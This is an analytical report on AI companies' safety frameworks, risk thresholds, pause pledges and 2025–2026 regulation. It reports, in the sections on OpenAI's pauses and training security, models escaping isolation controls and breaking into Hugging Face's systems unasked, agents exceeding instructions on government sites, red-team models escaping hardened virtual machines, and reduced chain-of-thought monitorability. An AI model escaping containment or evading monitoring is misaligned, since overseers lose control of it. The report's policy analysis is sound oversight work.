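xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and according to SaferAI's study by Stelling and colleagues, the model's results on cyber tests exceeded the limits in xAI's draft framework. A month later, the company published a final framework without those limits. The study cites AI Lab Watch for the comparison and finds no clear justification for the ways xAI weakened its framework between versions, although the Seoul commitments call for one.

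The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show that Grok 4 broke a rule. The draft was meant for models not yet in development in February 2025, which may have excluded Grok 4, and its limits were only examples.

The draft's limits were also lower than the scores of existing models. The leading model of 2024 had scored 35% on Cybench, against the draft's limit of 30%, and GPT-4 exceeded the limit on WMDP-Cyber. If the limits applied to a model's underlying abilities, almost any competitive new model would have failed. They make more sense as limits on what a model will do with its safeguards in place, such as training to refuse dangerous questions. The draft supports this reading, since it calls safeguards adequate "only if" the scores stay within the limits. The AI Lab Watch post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* finds the draft ambiguous on this point, and objects that a benchmark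 score after safeguards is the wrong thing to measure. If a model has dangerous abilities, the important question is how well its safeguards withstand people trying to get around them.

In its final framework, xAI made a different argument about cyber risk. It said that outside testers had given its models realistic tasks that required finding and combining many security flaws, and that the models remained below the level of a human professional. This may be better evidence than a multiple-choice test. But xAI had replaced a public limit with a description of its current models, and it didn't say how close to a professional a model could come before it would need stronger safeguards.

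### What should a number earn?

xAI's 57% was eight times Anthropic's score, although its numbers were partly placeholders in a document that did not yet apply to any model. The same table gave xAI 5% and Anthropic 43% for defining how well they would protect dangerous models from theft. A reader who looked only at risk tolerance would have had a very misleading impression of which company was better prepared. If raters reward any number, companies can improve their scores by publishing limits that are easy to meet or have little to do with danger.

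The Future of Life Institute noted this problem in its late 2025 evidence sheet. xAI's two remaining thresholds were not connected to any specific threat scenario, and the company didn't say which safeguards it would add or change if a model exceeded them. The panel made the same objection in July 2026, calling the thresholds "effectively non-binding", and advised xAI to connect them to decisions about model releases.

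Still, xAI's numerical limit made one failure easy to prove. The company's final framework set a maximum dishonesty rate of 50% on MASK. About a week after publishing it, xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%. Stein-Perlman pointed out the breach, and The Information, a technology news site, reported that company documents showed xAI had violated its own policy.

A numerical limit can be good evidence of whether a company keeps its word even if it is poor evidence of whether a model is safe. Raters should give one score for whether an outsider can check the limit and another for whether the company has shown that exceeding it would be dangerous. xAI's MASK limit deserved a high score on the first and a very low score on the second.

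SaferAI's current criteria come closer to this, because they also cover whether a company has justified its thresholds with a model of how harm would occur. Companies also lose points under these criteria for becoming less precise. Stelling and colleagues lowered Google DeepMind's scores after version 3.0 of its framework removed an example of AI progress at twice the 2020 to 2024 rate and referred only to "historical rates".

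### How far to trust the ratings

Scoring takes judgement, even with 65 criteria. At SaferAI, one researcher made the first assessment in three areas and another covered governance, then two colleagues checked the scores for consistency. Some scores are still odd. One criterion is whether a company expresses its risk tolerance at least partly in numbers. OpenAI got 10% for defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, and Meta got 10% for hoping to encourage research on measuring risk, but xAI got 0% despite giving a figure of 100 deaths. These differences barely affect the totals, but they are a reason to ignore small gaps between companies.

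The study also states that no company has a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, such as a refusal rate above 99%. xAI's limit of answering 1 in 20 restricted questions appears to be such a threshold. The criterion requires a numeric safeguard threshold to match each capability threshold, so the raters may have decided that xAI had no capability thresholds left to match. Readers can challenge decisions like this one because SaferAI publishes its reasoning for every score. They can check less of the institute panel's work because its individual grades are confidential.

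SaferAI discloses in the study that it helped write G42's framework. G42 came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, and scored 90% on several criteria, including those covering its management risk committee and annual external audits. A company that takes advice from the people who write the criteria will tend to meet them, so the high scores don't prove favouritism. The commitments are also real, and other companies could adopt them. But SaferAI was partly assessing its own advice, so an independent rater could better judge whether G42 deserves third place.

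The ratings also go out of date quickly. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Naver and xAI have replaced the frameworks that SaferAI scored, and the version xAI put into effect in June 2026 is newer than the evidence used in either rating.

Finally, SaferAI checks whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process would work. A company could score well with a precise threshold that is far too high. It could also have better safeguards than its framework describes, or fail to follow the framework. SaferAI gives the example of Grok 4, which xAI released without a model card even though its framework included a commitment to share test results. Fortune (2025) also reported that the company appeared to be breaking with industry standards. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that without independent audits, outsiders can't tell whether a company is more or less careful than its document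 suggests.

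## Did the thresholds bind when models came close to them?

Thresholds have led AI companies to add safeguards and delay some work, but they did not cause the most drastic decisions of 2026. Anthropic withheld a model from general release for reasons outside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI twice halted training after its models did things nobody had asked for. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn their promises to pause unilaterally. Those promises were their versions of Commitment IV, under which a company will not develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below its threshold.

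### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

The early warnings came from tests of biological knowledge. METR records that before OpenAI added safeguards to its deep research system, it found the system was "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Anthropic's policy called for stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), once a model could significantly help novices with weapons such as biological ones. In May 2025, Anthropic could not establish whether its newest models had reached that point, but it activated the safeguards anyway.

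Anthropic later described a "zone of ambiguity" around the threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

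In this case a threshold set in advance largely worked as intended. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers, and that it could introduce the ASL-3 safeguards at a reasonable cost. The company had to judge when to introduce them, since nobody had shown that a model had crossed the threshold, and it chose to be cautious.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard that it had to meet later that month. The standard no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the main danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a way of getting around the safeguards) than from theft. The argument is plausible, but outsiders will naturally be suspicious of the timing.

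### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. It had found thousands of them, in virtually every major operating system and browser, and some runs cost less than $50, according to the Future of Life Institute. In the model's system card, which reports its tests and safeguards, Anthropic said it had decided not to make Mythos generally available because of a large increase in capabilities. Only a limited set of partners could use it, for defensive security work.

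No threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the limited release of Mythos. Anthropic had dropped its description of a dangerous cyber capability six weeks earlier, and the system card states that the decision "does not stem from" the policy's requirements. Participants in *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a LessWrong forum discussion, disagreed about what this meant. One reading was that the policy had failed to control the release. Another was that the release was limited because Mythos posed a specific danger, rather than the danger from an overly powerful general intelligence that the policy was meant to address.

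Either way, Anthropic decided to restrict the model at the time, and nobody could have predicted that from its policy. The older version of the policy might not have made the decision much easier to predict, because Anthropic had never settled its exact cyber threshold. The restriction was still a costly and cautious choice, but a company with that much discretion can also choose to release its next model.

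The restriction also applied only to outsiders. Anthropic reported that its own staff used Mythos heavily for coding and generating data. That use is relevant to another threshold in the policy, for AI systems in a position to sabotage the organisation that relies on them. The policy also required Anthropic to publish a risk discussion if it released a significantly more capable model. The post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company failed to do this on time.

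### OpenAI's first Critical model

GPT-6 Astra is a better test of a threshold set in advance. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development as well as before release. On 7 August 2026, the company determined that Astra might have reached that level for cyber capability.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the immediate effects of the determination. OpenAI extended monitoring, previously required only for training and evaluations, to all use of Astra with tools. It applied its strictest security to work involving the model, and a significant number of tasks remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. It expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within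 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

The threshold therefore imposed real burdens before release, but it made release conditional rather than banning it. On 3 September, 27 days after the determination, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised all paying ChatGPT users access over the following days. ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026) reported that the public version was limited to defensive security work and that OpenAI planned to open the more advanced functions in stages through Daybreak, its programme for defenders.

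It is harder to tell whether the safeguards were sufficient, because OpenAI has not published how much risk may remain at the Critical level. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), OpenAI reported in Astra's system card a substantial decline in chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well people can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. OpenAI's monitoring system examines that reasoning along with the model's actions, so the company had less insight into the first model it classified as Critical.

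### Pauses that no threshold required

OpenAI had already slowed its work because of an accident during internal security tests with reduced safeguards. Its models escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. In mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

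OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the incident and the evidence about Astra. But Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the first halt came in July, before the company made its determination about Astra, so the incident was probably the more important cause.

A second halt followed in September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. In one case, they found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

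Days later OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. The new version was more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). When OpenAI launched the original Astra, it had described a test in which the model never went beyond its authorised target, while an earlier model without its usual safeguards did so 48% of the time. That result evidently did not guarantee that the next version would behave as well.

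The capability thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, but not this kind of behaviour. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) puts long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards in a separate research category, for dangers that do not yet meet the company's criteria for full tracking. OpenAI had therefore anticipated the problems that made it stop work, but had not set thresholds for them.

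The pauses show that a company can act decisively without a threshold. They also show the disadvantage of relying on incidents, which reveal a danger only after something has gone wrong. Because the "bar" for GPT-6.1 Astra was not a published threshold, outsiders could not tell how far short the model fell or what it would take to pass.

### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The promise also covered deployment. It remained in every version up to 2.2, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

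Version 3.0, from February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It still promises to delay development and deployment in some situations, listed in an appendix. The table's first three rows summarise that appendix, and the last row is inferred from what the appendix omits.

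| Situation | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have a comparable model | Yes, until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with comparable models have strong safeguards | Yes, until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Not necessarily, but it will make a significant effort to match it |
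| A close competitor has weak safeguards, or nobody outside knows how good they are | No |

People worry most about a race in the last situation, which may be the most common. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies.

The first two promises also cover only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. If a model crossed the threshold for novel biological weapons but could not automate research, neither promise would require a delay. Anthropic plans specific protections for such a model and promises to keep them at least as strong as ASL-3. In April 2026, it clarified that it would also "strongly consider" a pause in cases that the appendix does not cover, but it did not promise one.

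### Changes at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI kept its basic rule on safeguards for High and Critical models. But in April 2025 it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework set conditions for halting work, but its early warnings did not require a halt. When a model reached an alert threshold, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council would review and approve a response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*. Competitors' actions can also affect which protections Google DeepMind adopts and how much remaining risk it accepts.

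Meta's 2025 framework had the plainest pledge of the four, to stop development if the company could not mitigate a critical risk. More models should meet the looser test in its 2026 framework, but a company can broaden a threshold and still weaken what it promises to do when a model reaches it.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as models approached dangerous limits, and that some had made their pledges depend on competitors. Reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". The institute advised Anthropic and Google DeepMind to restore their commitments.

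The verdict fairly describes the promises, although some companies retreated further than others. Anthropic removed a general duty to pause, while OpenAI kept its rule but added an exception. The verdict also came before most of OpenAI's pauses, which showed that the company was willing to stop training unilaterally, at least for a few weeks, even after weakening its pledge.

### How a marginal risk clause moves the limit

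A marginal risk clause makes a limit that looks fixed depend on competitors' releases. Suppose a company will not release a model that adds more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a catastrophe. If its new model would add a 1 in 1,000 chance and nothing similar exists, the company has to improve its safeguards or keep the model private.

Then a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with few protections. Criminals can now use that one, so the first company estimates that its own release would add only 1 in 20,000. With a marginal risk clause, it can go ahead without improving anything. If four more companies reason the same way, and each adds 1 in 20,000, the total is:

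1/1,000 + 5 × 1/20,000 = 1/800

All five followers stayed below their limit, but the least careful company in effect set the limit for everyone, so the public faces more than 12 times the risk that any follower would have accepted for a model on its own.

The reasoning behind the clause is sound if the weights of a competitor's model are already on thousands of computers, because withholding a similar model may then prevent very little harm. It is much weaker if the competitor could still withdraw its model or a government could restrict it. It also depends on comparing the two models accurately, and companies have an incentive to believe that their competitors' models are as capable as their own and less well protected.

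OpenAI attaches four conditions to its clause. It must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, conclude that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". The public acknowledgement is valuable because it would let outsiders challenge the decision. The requirement to remain more protective is weaker than it sounds, because a company can meet it with inadequate safeguards if its competitor's are worse.

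Anthropic instead sets conditions on the analysis. If it considers the absolute risk from the industry's systems high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe its efforts to encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total. This would prevent the worst misuse of marginal reasoning, which is calling a dangerous model safe because other dangerous models exist.

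### Would a lone pause reduce risk?

Anthropic defends its changes as a response to a collective action problem, in which no company can achieve a good result by acting alone. The public cares about the total risk from all developers. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

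A simple example shows what this argument needs. Suppose five companies each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

If one company pauses and the others carry on as before, the chance falls:

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%

So if one company pauses alone, the total risk falls by about a fifth, unless the pause makes the other companies more dangerous. The pause would increase the total risk only if the risk from each of the remaining four rose from 1% to more than about 1.25%. This could happen if customers and money moved to less careful companies, or if competitors no longer had a careful leader to imitate. The pause could also lower their risk, if it alarmed regulators or embarrassed other companies into improving their safeguards.

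The disagreement is therefore about how competitors and governments would react, and Anthropic's policy contains no estimate of that. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It changed its promise in anticipation of that situation, before reaching the higher levels at which the promise would have been hardest to keep.

Anthropic's argument about feasibility is stronger. Its old policy would eventually have required protection against the most capable state attackers. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, found that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The company could have kept its pledge by defining the future safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but it admitted the problem instead, which was more honest. Yet a promise to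 pause is meant for exactly the case where a company cannot build adequate safeguards, so the difficulty of building them is an odd reason to drop the promise.

The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But they would act only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. The proposals did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

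OpenAI went somewhat further in a proposal described in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Developers would agree on a series of limits and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The company argued that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind. It left the exact threshold open, so the industry would still have to decide where to set it, as the Seoul commitments had asked each company to do.

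### Do the revised texts still meet Commitment IV?

The Seoul text allows companies to change their approaches if they publish the changes and give reasons. Anthropic clearly did both, with a long explanation and a changelog covering every version. OpenAI published its marginal risk clause and the conditions for using it, though its announcement covered how the clause works more than why the company needed it. In its framework, Google DeepMind gave the reason that some protections do much less good if only one company adopts them.

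Publishing reasons satisfies the rule on changes, but Commitment IV still applies, and it has no exception for competition. The earlier promises by Anthropic and Meta matched it closely, but Anthropic's current policy does not. If a model posed a risk that Anthropic could not contain and a less careful competitor was close behind, the company would have no duty to stop. It would have to explain why the benefits justified the risk, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer would normally decide.

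A company could reply that the Seoul text lets it define thresholds by the context of deployment and "other relevant risk factors". On that reading, it could set a threshold for intolerable risk that counts only the risk it adds to what competitors have already created, and promise never to exceed it. This would satisfy the wording of Commitment IV, but the promise would become easier to keep as the industry became more dangerous. Governments and the public could hardly have understood the pledge that way in May 2024.

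OpenAI comes closer to meeting the commitment because it kept its rule against deploying models without adequate safeguards and allowed an exception only if overall risk does not meaningfully increase. Google DeepMind is harder to assess because it has not said what level of remaining risk is acceptable.

The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises by AI companies worthless. That last view goes too far, because thresholds prompted Anthropic to add safeguards in 2025 and OpenAI to do so in 2026. It is more defensible to say that companies have kept their promises to add manageable safeguards better than their promises to stop.

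### OpenAI's September guidelines

On 28 September 2026, between its second halt and the resumption of training, OpenAI proposed a different kind of check in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an organised, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that AI developers cannot yet match the rigour of those industries.

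*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, describes the process. The training team documents how it will keep the model's behaviour in line with its instructions, and how it will isolate and monitor the model. Another member of staff looks for flaws in the team's argument and writes a dissenting report, to which the team has to respond. Senior leaders in research and safety, including the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.

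The guidelines reverse the burden of proof. Development stops unless the team can make a convincing case for continuing, whereas under a capability threshold it continues until someone shows, or at least suspects, that a model has crossed it. This approach would have suited the incidents of 2026, which did not fit OpenAI's thresholds. The individual veto is also a stronger check than the older arrangement, in which leaders could reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice.

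The guidelines also require a plan to pause all affected runs if someone discovers a flaw that could invalidate the safety case. Someone could realistically discover such a flaw. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company had used its strongest models to attack its own defences. The models found new routes to the internet and ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, which are meant to keep a program isolated.

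OpenAI was already applying the guidelines internally when it published them, but they bind only OpenAI, and everyone with a veto works for the company. The guidelines also still need a threshold, because a reviewer who reads the safety case and the dissenting report has to decide how much risk is too much.

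## What have governments done about thresholds since Seoul?

No government is known to have decided for AI companies how much risk is too much. In Seoul, 27 nations and the European Union planned to identify thresholds for severe risk, but the next two summits ended without any. Newer rules in the EU, California and New York require large developers to set thresholds, but each company chooses its own. California and New York have also defined how much harm counts as catastrophic, but not how high a probability of that harm is acceptable.

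### The 27-nation pledge

Ministers adopted the pledge on 22 May 2024, the day after the companies announced theirs. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they planned to work with companies, civil society and academia to identify the thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be "severe absent appropriate mitigations". The companies had promised to publish thresholds by the Paris summit, but the ministers had only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" by then.

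The British government described the pledge more boldly in its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), calling it the first agreement between countries to develop "shared risk thresholds". Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, said that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". Computer Weekly reported in the headline of *AI Seoul Summit* that the nations would set red lines, but noted in the article that the statement lacked specificity. The ministers' statement did not describe the thresholds as shared, and its wording would have allowed each country to propose a different one.

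The ministers did name two dangers, the first being a model that could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in making or using chemical or biological weapons. The second was a model that could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. These were sensible dangers to start with, and many companies worry about them too. But the ministers gave no baseline for meaningful assistance, so their wording has the same weakness as "meaningful uplift" in a company's framework. They also left out cyberattacks, the first danger for which OpenAI later classified a model as Critical.

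Even a finished set of government thresholds would have established only when a model needs safeguards, because its risks would be severe without them. It would not have settled the harder question of how much risk may remain once safeguards are in place, which the companies had promised to answer themselves.

China took part in the Seoul discussions but did not sign the ministers' statement. Every other government with a company among the twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments signed it. The Chinese companies Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI promised to set thresholds with input from their home government, which had made no such pledge.

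### Paris and New Delhi

The ministers' proposals were due at the Paris summit of February 2025. Krishnamurthy (2025) reported in *AI Action Summit*, an article for the Indian magazine Down To Earth, that India, China, the European Commission and more than 50 countries signed the summit's main text, a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. Krishnamurthy also reported that the summit sidelined discussion of AI's risks.

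Officials had already settled the wording of the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) when it went out to delegations on 7 February, three days before the Paris summit opened. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They set no thresholds and did not mention the proposals for them that were due that month.

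The British government said it refused because the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with harder questions of national security. Thresholds would have supplied some of that clarity, but Britain had co-hosted the Seoul summit with South Korea and so shared responsibility for the missing proposals.

India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. This time the United States and Britain both endorsed the declaration, which dealt mainly with spreading access to AI and its benefits. It emphasised voluntary, industry-led safety measures and contained no threshold for severe risk. AI companies also made new promises in New Delhi, but these were about sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages.

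The pledge may have faded partly because nobody was responsible for it. The ministers asked their AI safety institutes to share good practice and develop guidelines for testing, but they did not choose a body to draft the thresholds. The focus of the summits also changed. Donald Trump had returned to the White House three weeks before the Paris summit, and his vice-president, JD Vance, said there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

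### What the rules now require

Legislators and regulators went further than the summits. The table compares the ministers' pledge with the main rules that followed.

| Text | Harm it covers | Limit on probability | Who sets the capability thresholds | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | "Severe" risks, not defined | None | Governments, working with others | None |
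| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | "Systemic" risks, with each company justifying what it accepts | None | Each company, in measurable tiers | None for breaking the code, but fines for breaching the AI Act |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | None beyond "foreseeable and material" | Each company | Up to $1 million per violation |
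| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | The same as California | The same as California | Each company | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

The EU's Code of Practice has the strictest requirements of these for the thresholds themselves. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show how they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Under Measure 4.1, a company divides each systemic risk into tiers based on what a model can do, and it may add risk estimates or other measures. The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company must justify why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable. It must also include a safety margin in case its tests understate a model's abilities or the model improves after testing.

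A company's framework for European law must include a tier that its models have not reached, so that the company has decided in advance what a more capable model would require. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no level above Critical, which Astra reached for cyber capability in 2026, so OpenAI needs a higher tier in its European framework. Companies must also estimate when they expect to pass the highest tier they have reached so far. This resembles the promise in Seoul to monitor how close a model is to a threshold.

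The code does not specify where the tiers should be. A company could set its next tier so high that no model would reach it for years, though it would have to defend that choice to the EU's AI Office. It is also unclear how much the word "measurable" rules out. A hacking test produces a measurable score, but a company might argue that a panel of experts can also measure whether a model gives novices meaningful help.

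The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and companies that sign the code have to estimate both. But they may express the result in words rather than numbers, and the EU has set no maximum level of risk.

The public may also never see the tiers. Signatories send their full frameworks to the AI Office, but they need to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Regulators could therefore know a company's exact limits while the public sees only vague terms such as "severe harm".

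The EU has stronger powers than California if a company chooses poor thresholds. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict or withdraw a model. These powers also cover Meta, which refused to sign the code but must still comply with the law.

### A size without a probability

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, places most of its duties on developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to the harm in the table by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying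 out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

New York's legislature originally set the RAISE Act's threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but the state lowered it to 50 to match California's before the act could take effect. The change made compliance easier for companies that operate in both states, but it also shows that 50 is a political choice rather than the result of a calculation.

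The figure is easy to check after a disaster, as are the death tolls that companies chose themselves. But a company has to decide beforehand whether the risk is "material", and legislators set no numerical threshold for that.

The Bureau of Reclamation's guideline for dams shows what a number might look like. The Bureau aims to keep expected harm at or below 0.001 deaths a year, so for an accident that kills 50 people, its limit would be:

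0.001 / 50 = 1 in 50,000 per year

Nobody has shown that AI companies should meet the standard for dams. But if California had adopted this limit, a company that estimated the risk at 1 in 1,000 would have known it needed better safeguards. Under the actual law, it could defend calling that risk either material or immaterial.

The words "single incident" leave another gap. If criminals used a model in 20 separate attacks that killed 40 people each, none of the attacks would count, even though 800 people would die. A single attack that killed 51 would count. A calculation of expected harm would include both cases. The restriction makes some sense, though, because legislators wanted to concentrate on disasters, and other laws cover ordinary crime.

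California was more exact than most companies about when information from a model counts towards catastrophic risk. It doesn't count if people can find it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large, general-purpose model of the kind that powers chatbots). A company therefore can't excuse its model's advice on weapons by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives the same advice. The rule limits the kind of marginal reasoning that has weakened several companies' own policies, but it applies only to information, not to an attack that a model carries out itself.

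California deliberately left the details to companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious danger if they wait. California's answer is to let companies design their own risk management, make them disclose the evidence behind it, and give public bodies the means to check the companies' claims. Illinois and New York have followed its example.

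This is a good argument for letting companies choose capability thresholds, which require technical knowledge and soon go out of date. It is a weaker argument for letting them decide what probability of disaster the public should have to accept. Companies know more than legislators about what their models can do, but that doesn't mean they know how much danger the public would tolerate.

### The price of a precise promise

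SB 53 made some previously voluntary promises enforceable. A large developer that fails to comply with its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only California's attorney general can bring a case.

The penalty unintentionally creates more legal risk for a company that makes a precise promise than for one that makes a vague promise. xAI's coding model exceeded the company's limit on the MASK benchmark in August 2025, before SB 53 was in force. If the law had applied, xAI could have been fined, and its numerical limit would have made the breach easy to prove. A company that had promised only to "take appropriate measures" against dishonesty could have argued that its measures were appropriate.

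By June 2026 xAI had removed its MASK limit. The timing fits the incentive but doesn't prove that the law was the reason.

In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without certain safeguards that the company's framework required for a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI answered that the framework required them only if such a model could also work autonomously for long periods. This defence depends on the wording being ambiguous, which OpenAI acknowledged. The company said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

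Several things limit the incentive. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company can't simply use vague language to hide a danger. The fine is small, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover, and bad publicity would probably cost more. Raters such as SaferAI also mark companies down for vagueness. But a lawyer reviewing a draft framework will still notice that the company could later be accused of breaching any specific figure it includes, and that the law offers no reward for including one.

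The law's effect will depend largely on how California carries it out. Ziosi and colleagues list how detailed frameworks should be among the early choices that will shape that effect for years. If officials treated a threshold without a test as incomplete, vague thresholds would also carry a legal risk, because a company can be penalized for failing to publish a framework that meets the requirements.

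### Anthropic's two standards

Some companies have responded by writing separate documents for the law and for their own policy. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework adopts the statutory figures for catastrophic risk. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy remains a voluntary statement of what Anthropic considers good practice, even where that differs from the law, and uses "catastrophic" only for far worse outcomes.

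Suppose criminals used a model to plan a chemical attack that killed 60 people. Under the Frontier Compliance Framework, this would be a catastrophe. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy it probably would not, terrible as it was. The contrast is greatest for novel weapons, where the voluntary policy refers to harm at least as bad as COVID-19. The official death toll of that pandemic is about seven million:

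7,000,000 / 50 = 140,000

The harm in the voluntary threshold is therefore about 140,000 times the one in the law.

There is a reasonable case for keeping both definitions. A company that put an attack with 60 victims in the same category as the end of civilisation would struggle to give the second enough attention. Anthropic also has to comply with the statutory definition, whether or not it finds it useful.

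The arrangement can still mislead people. If Anthropic reported that a new model's catastrophic risk was very low, the statement might be true under the voluntary definition but false under the legal one. A journalist or legislator would have to know which definition Anthropic was using.

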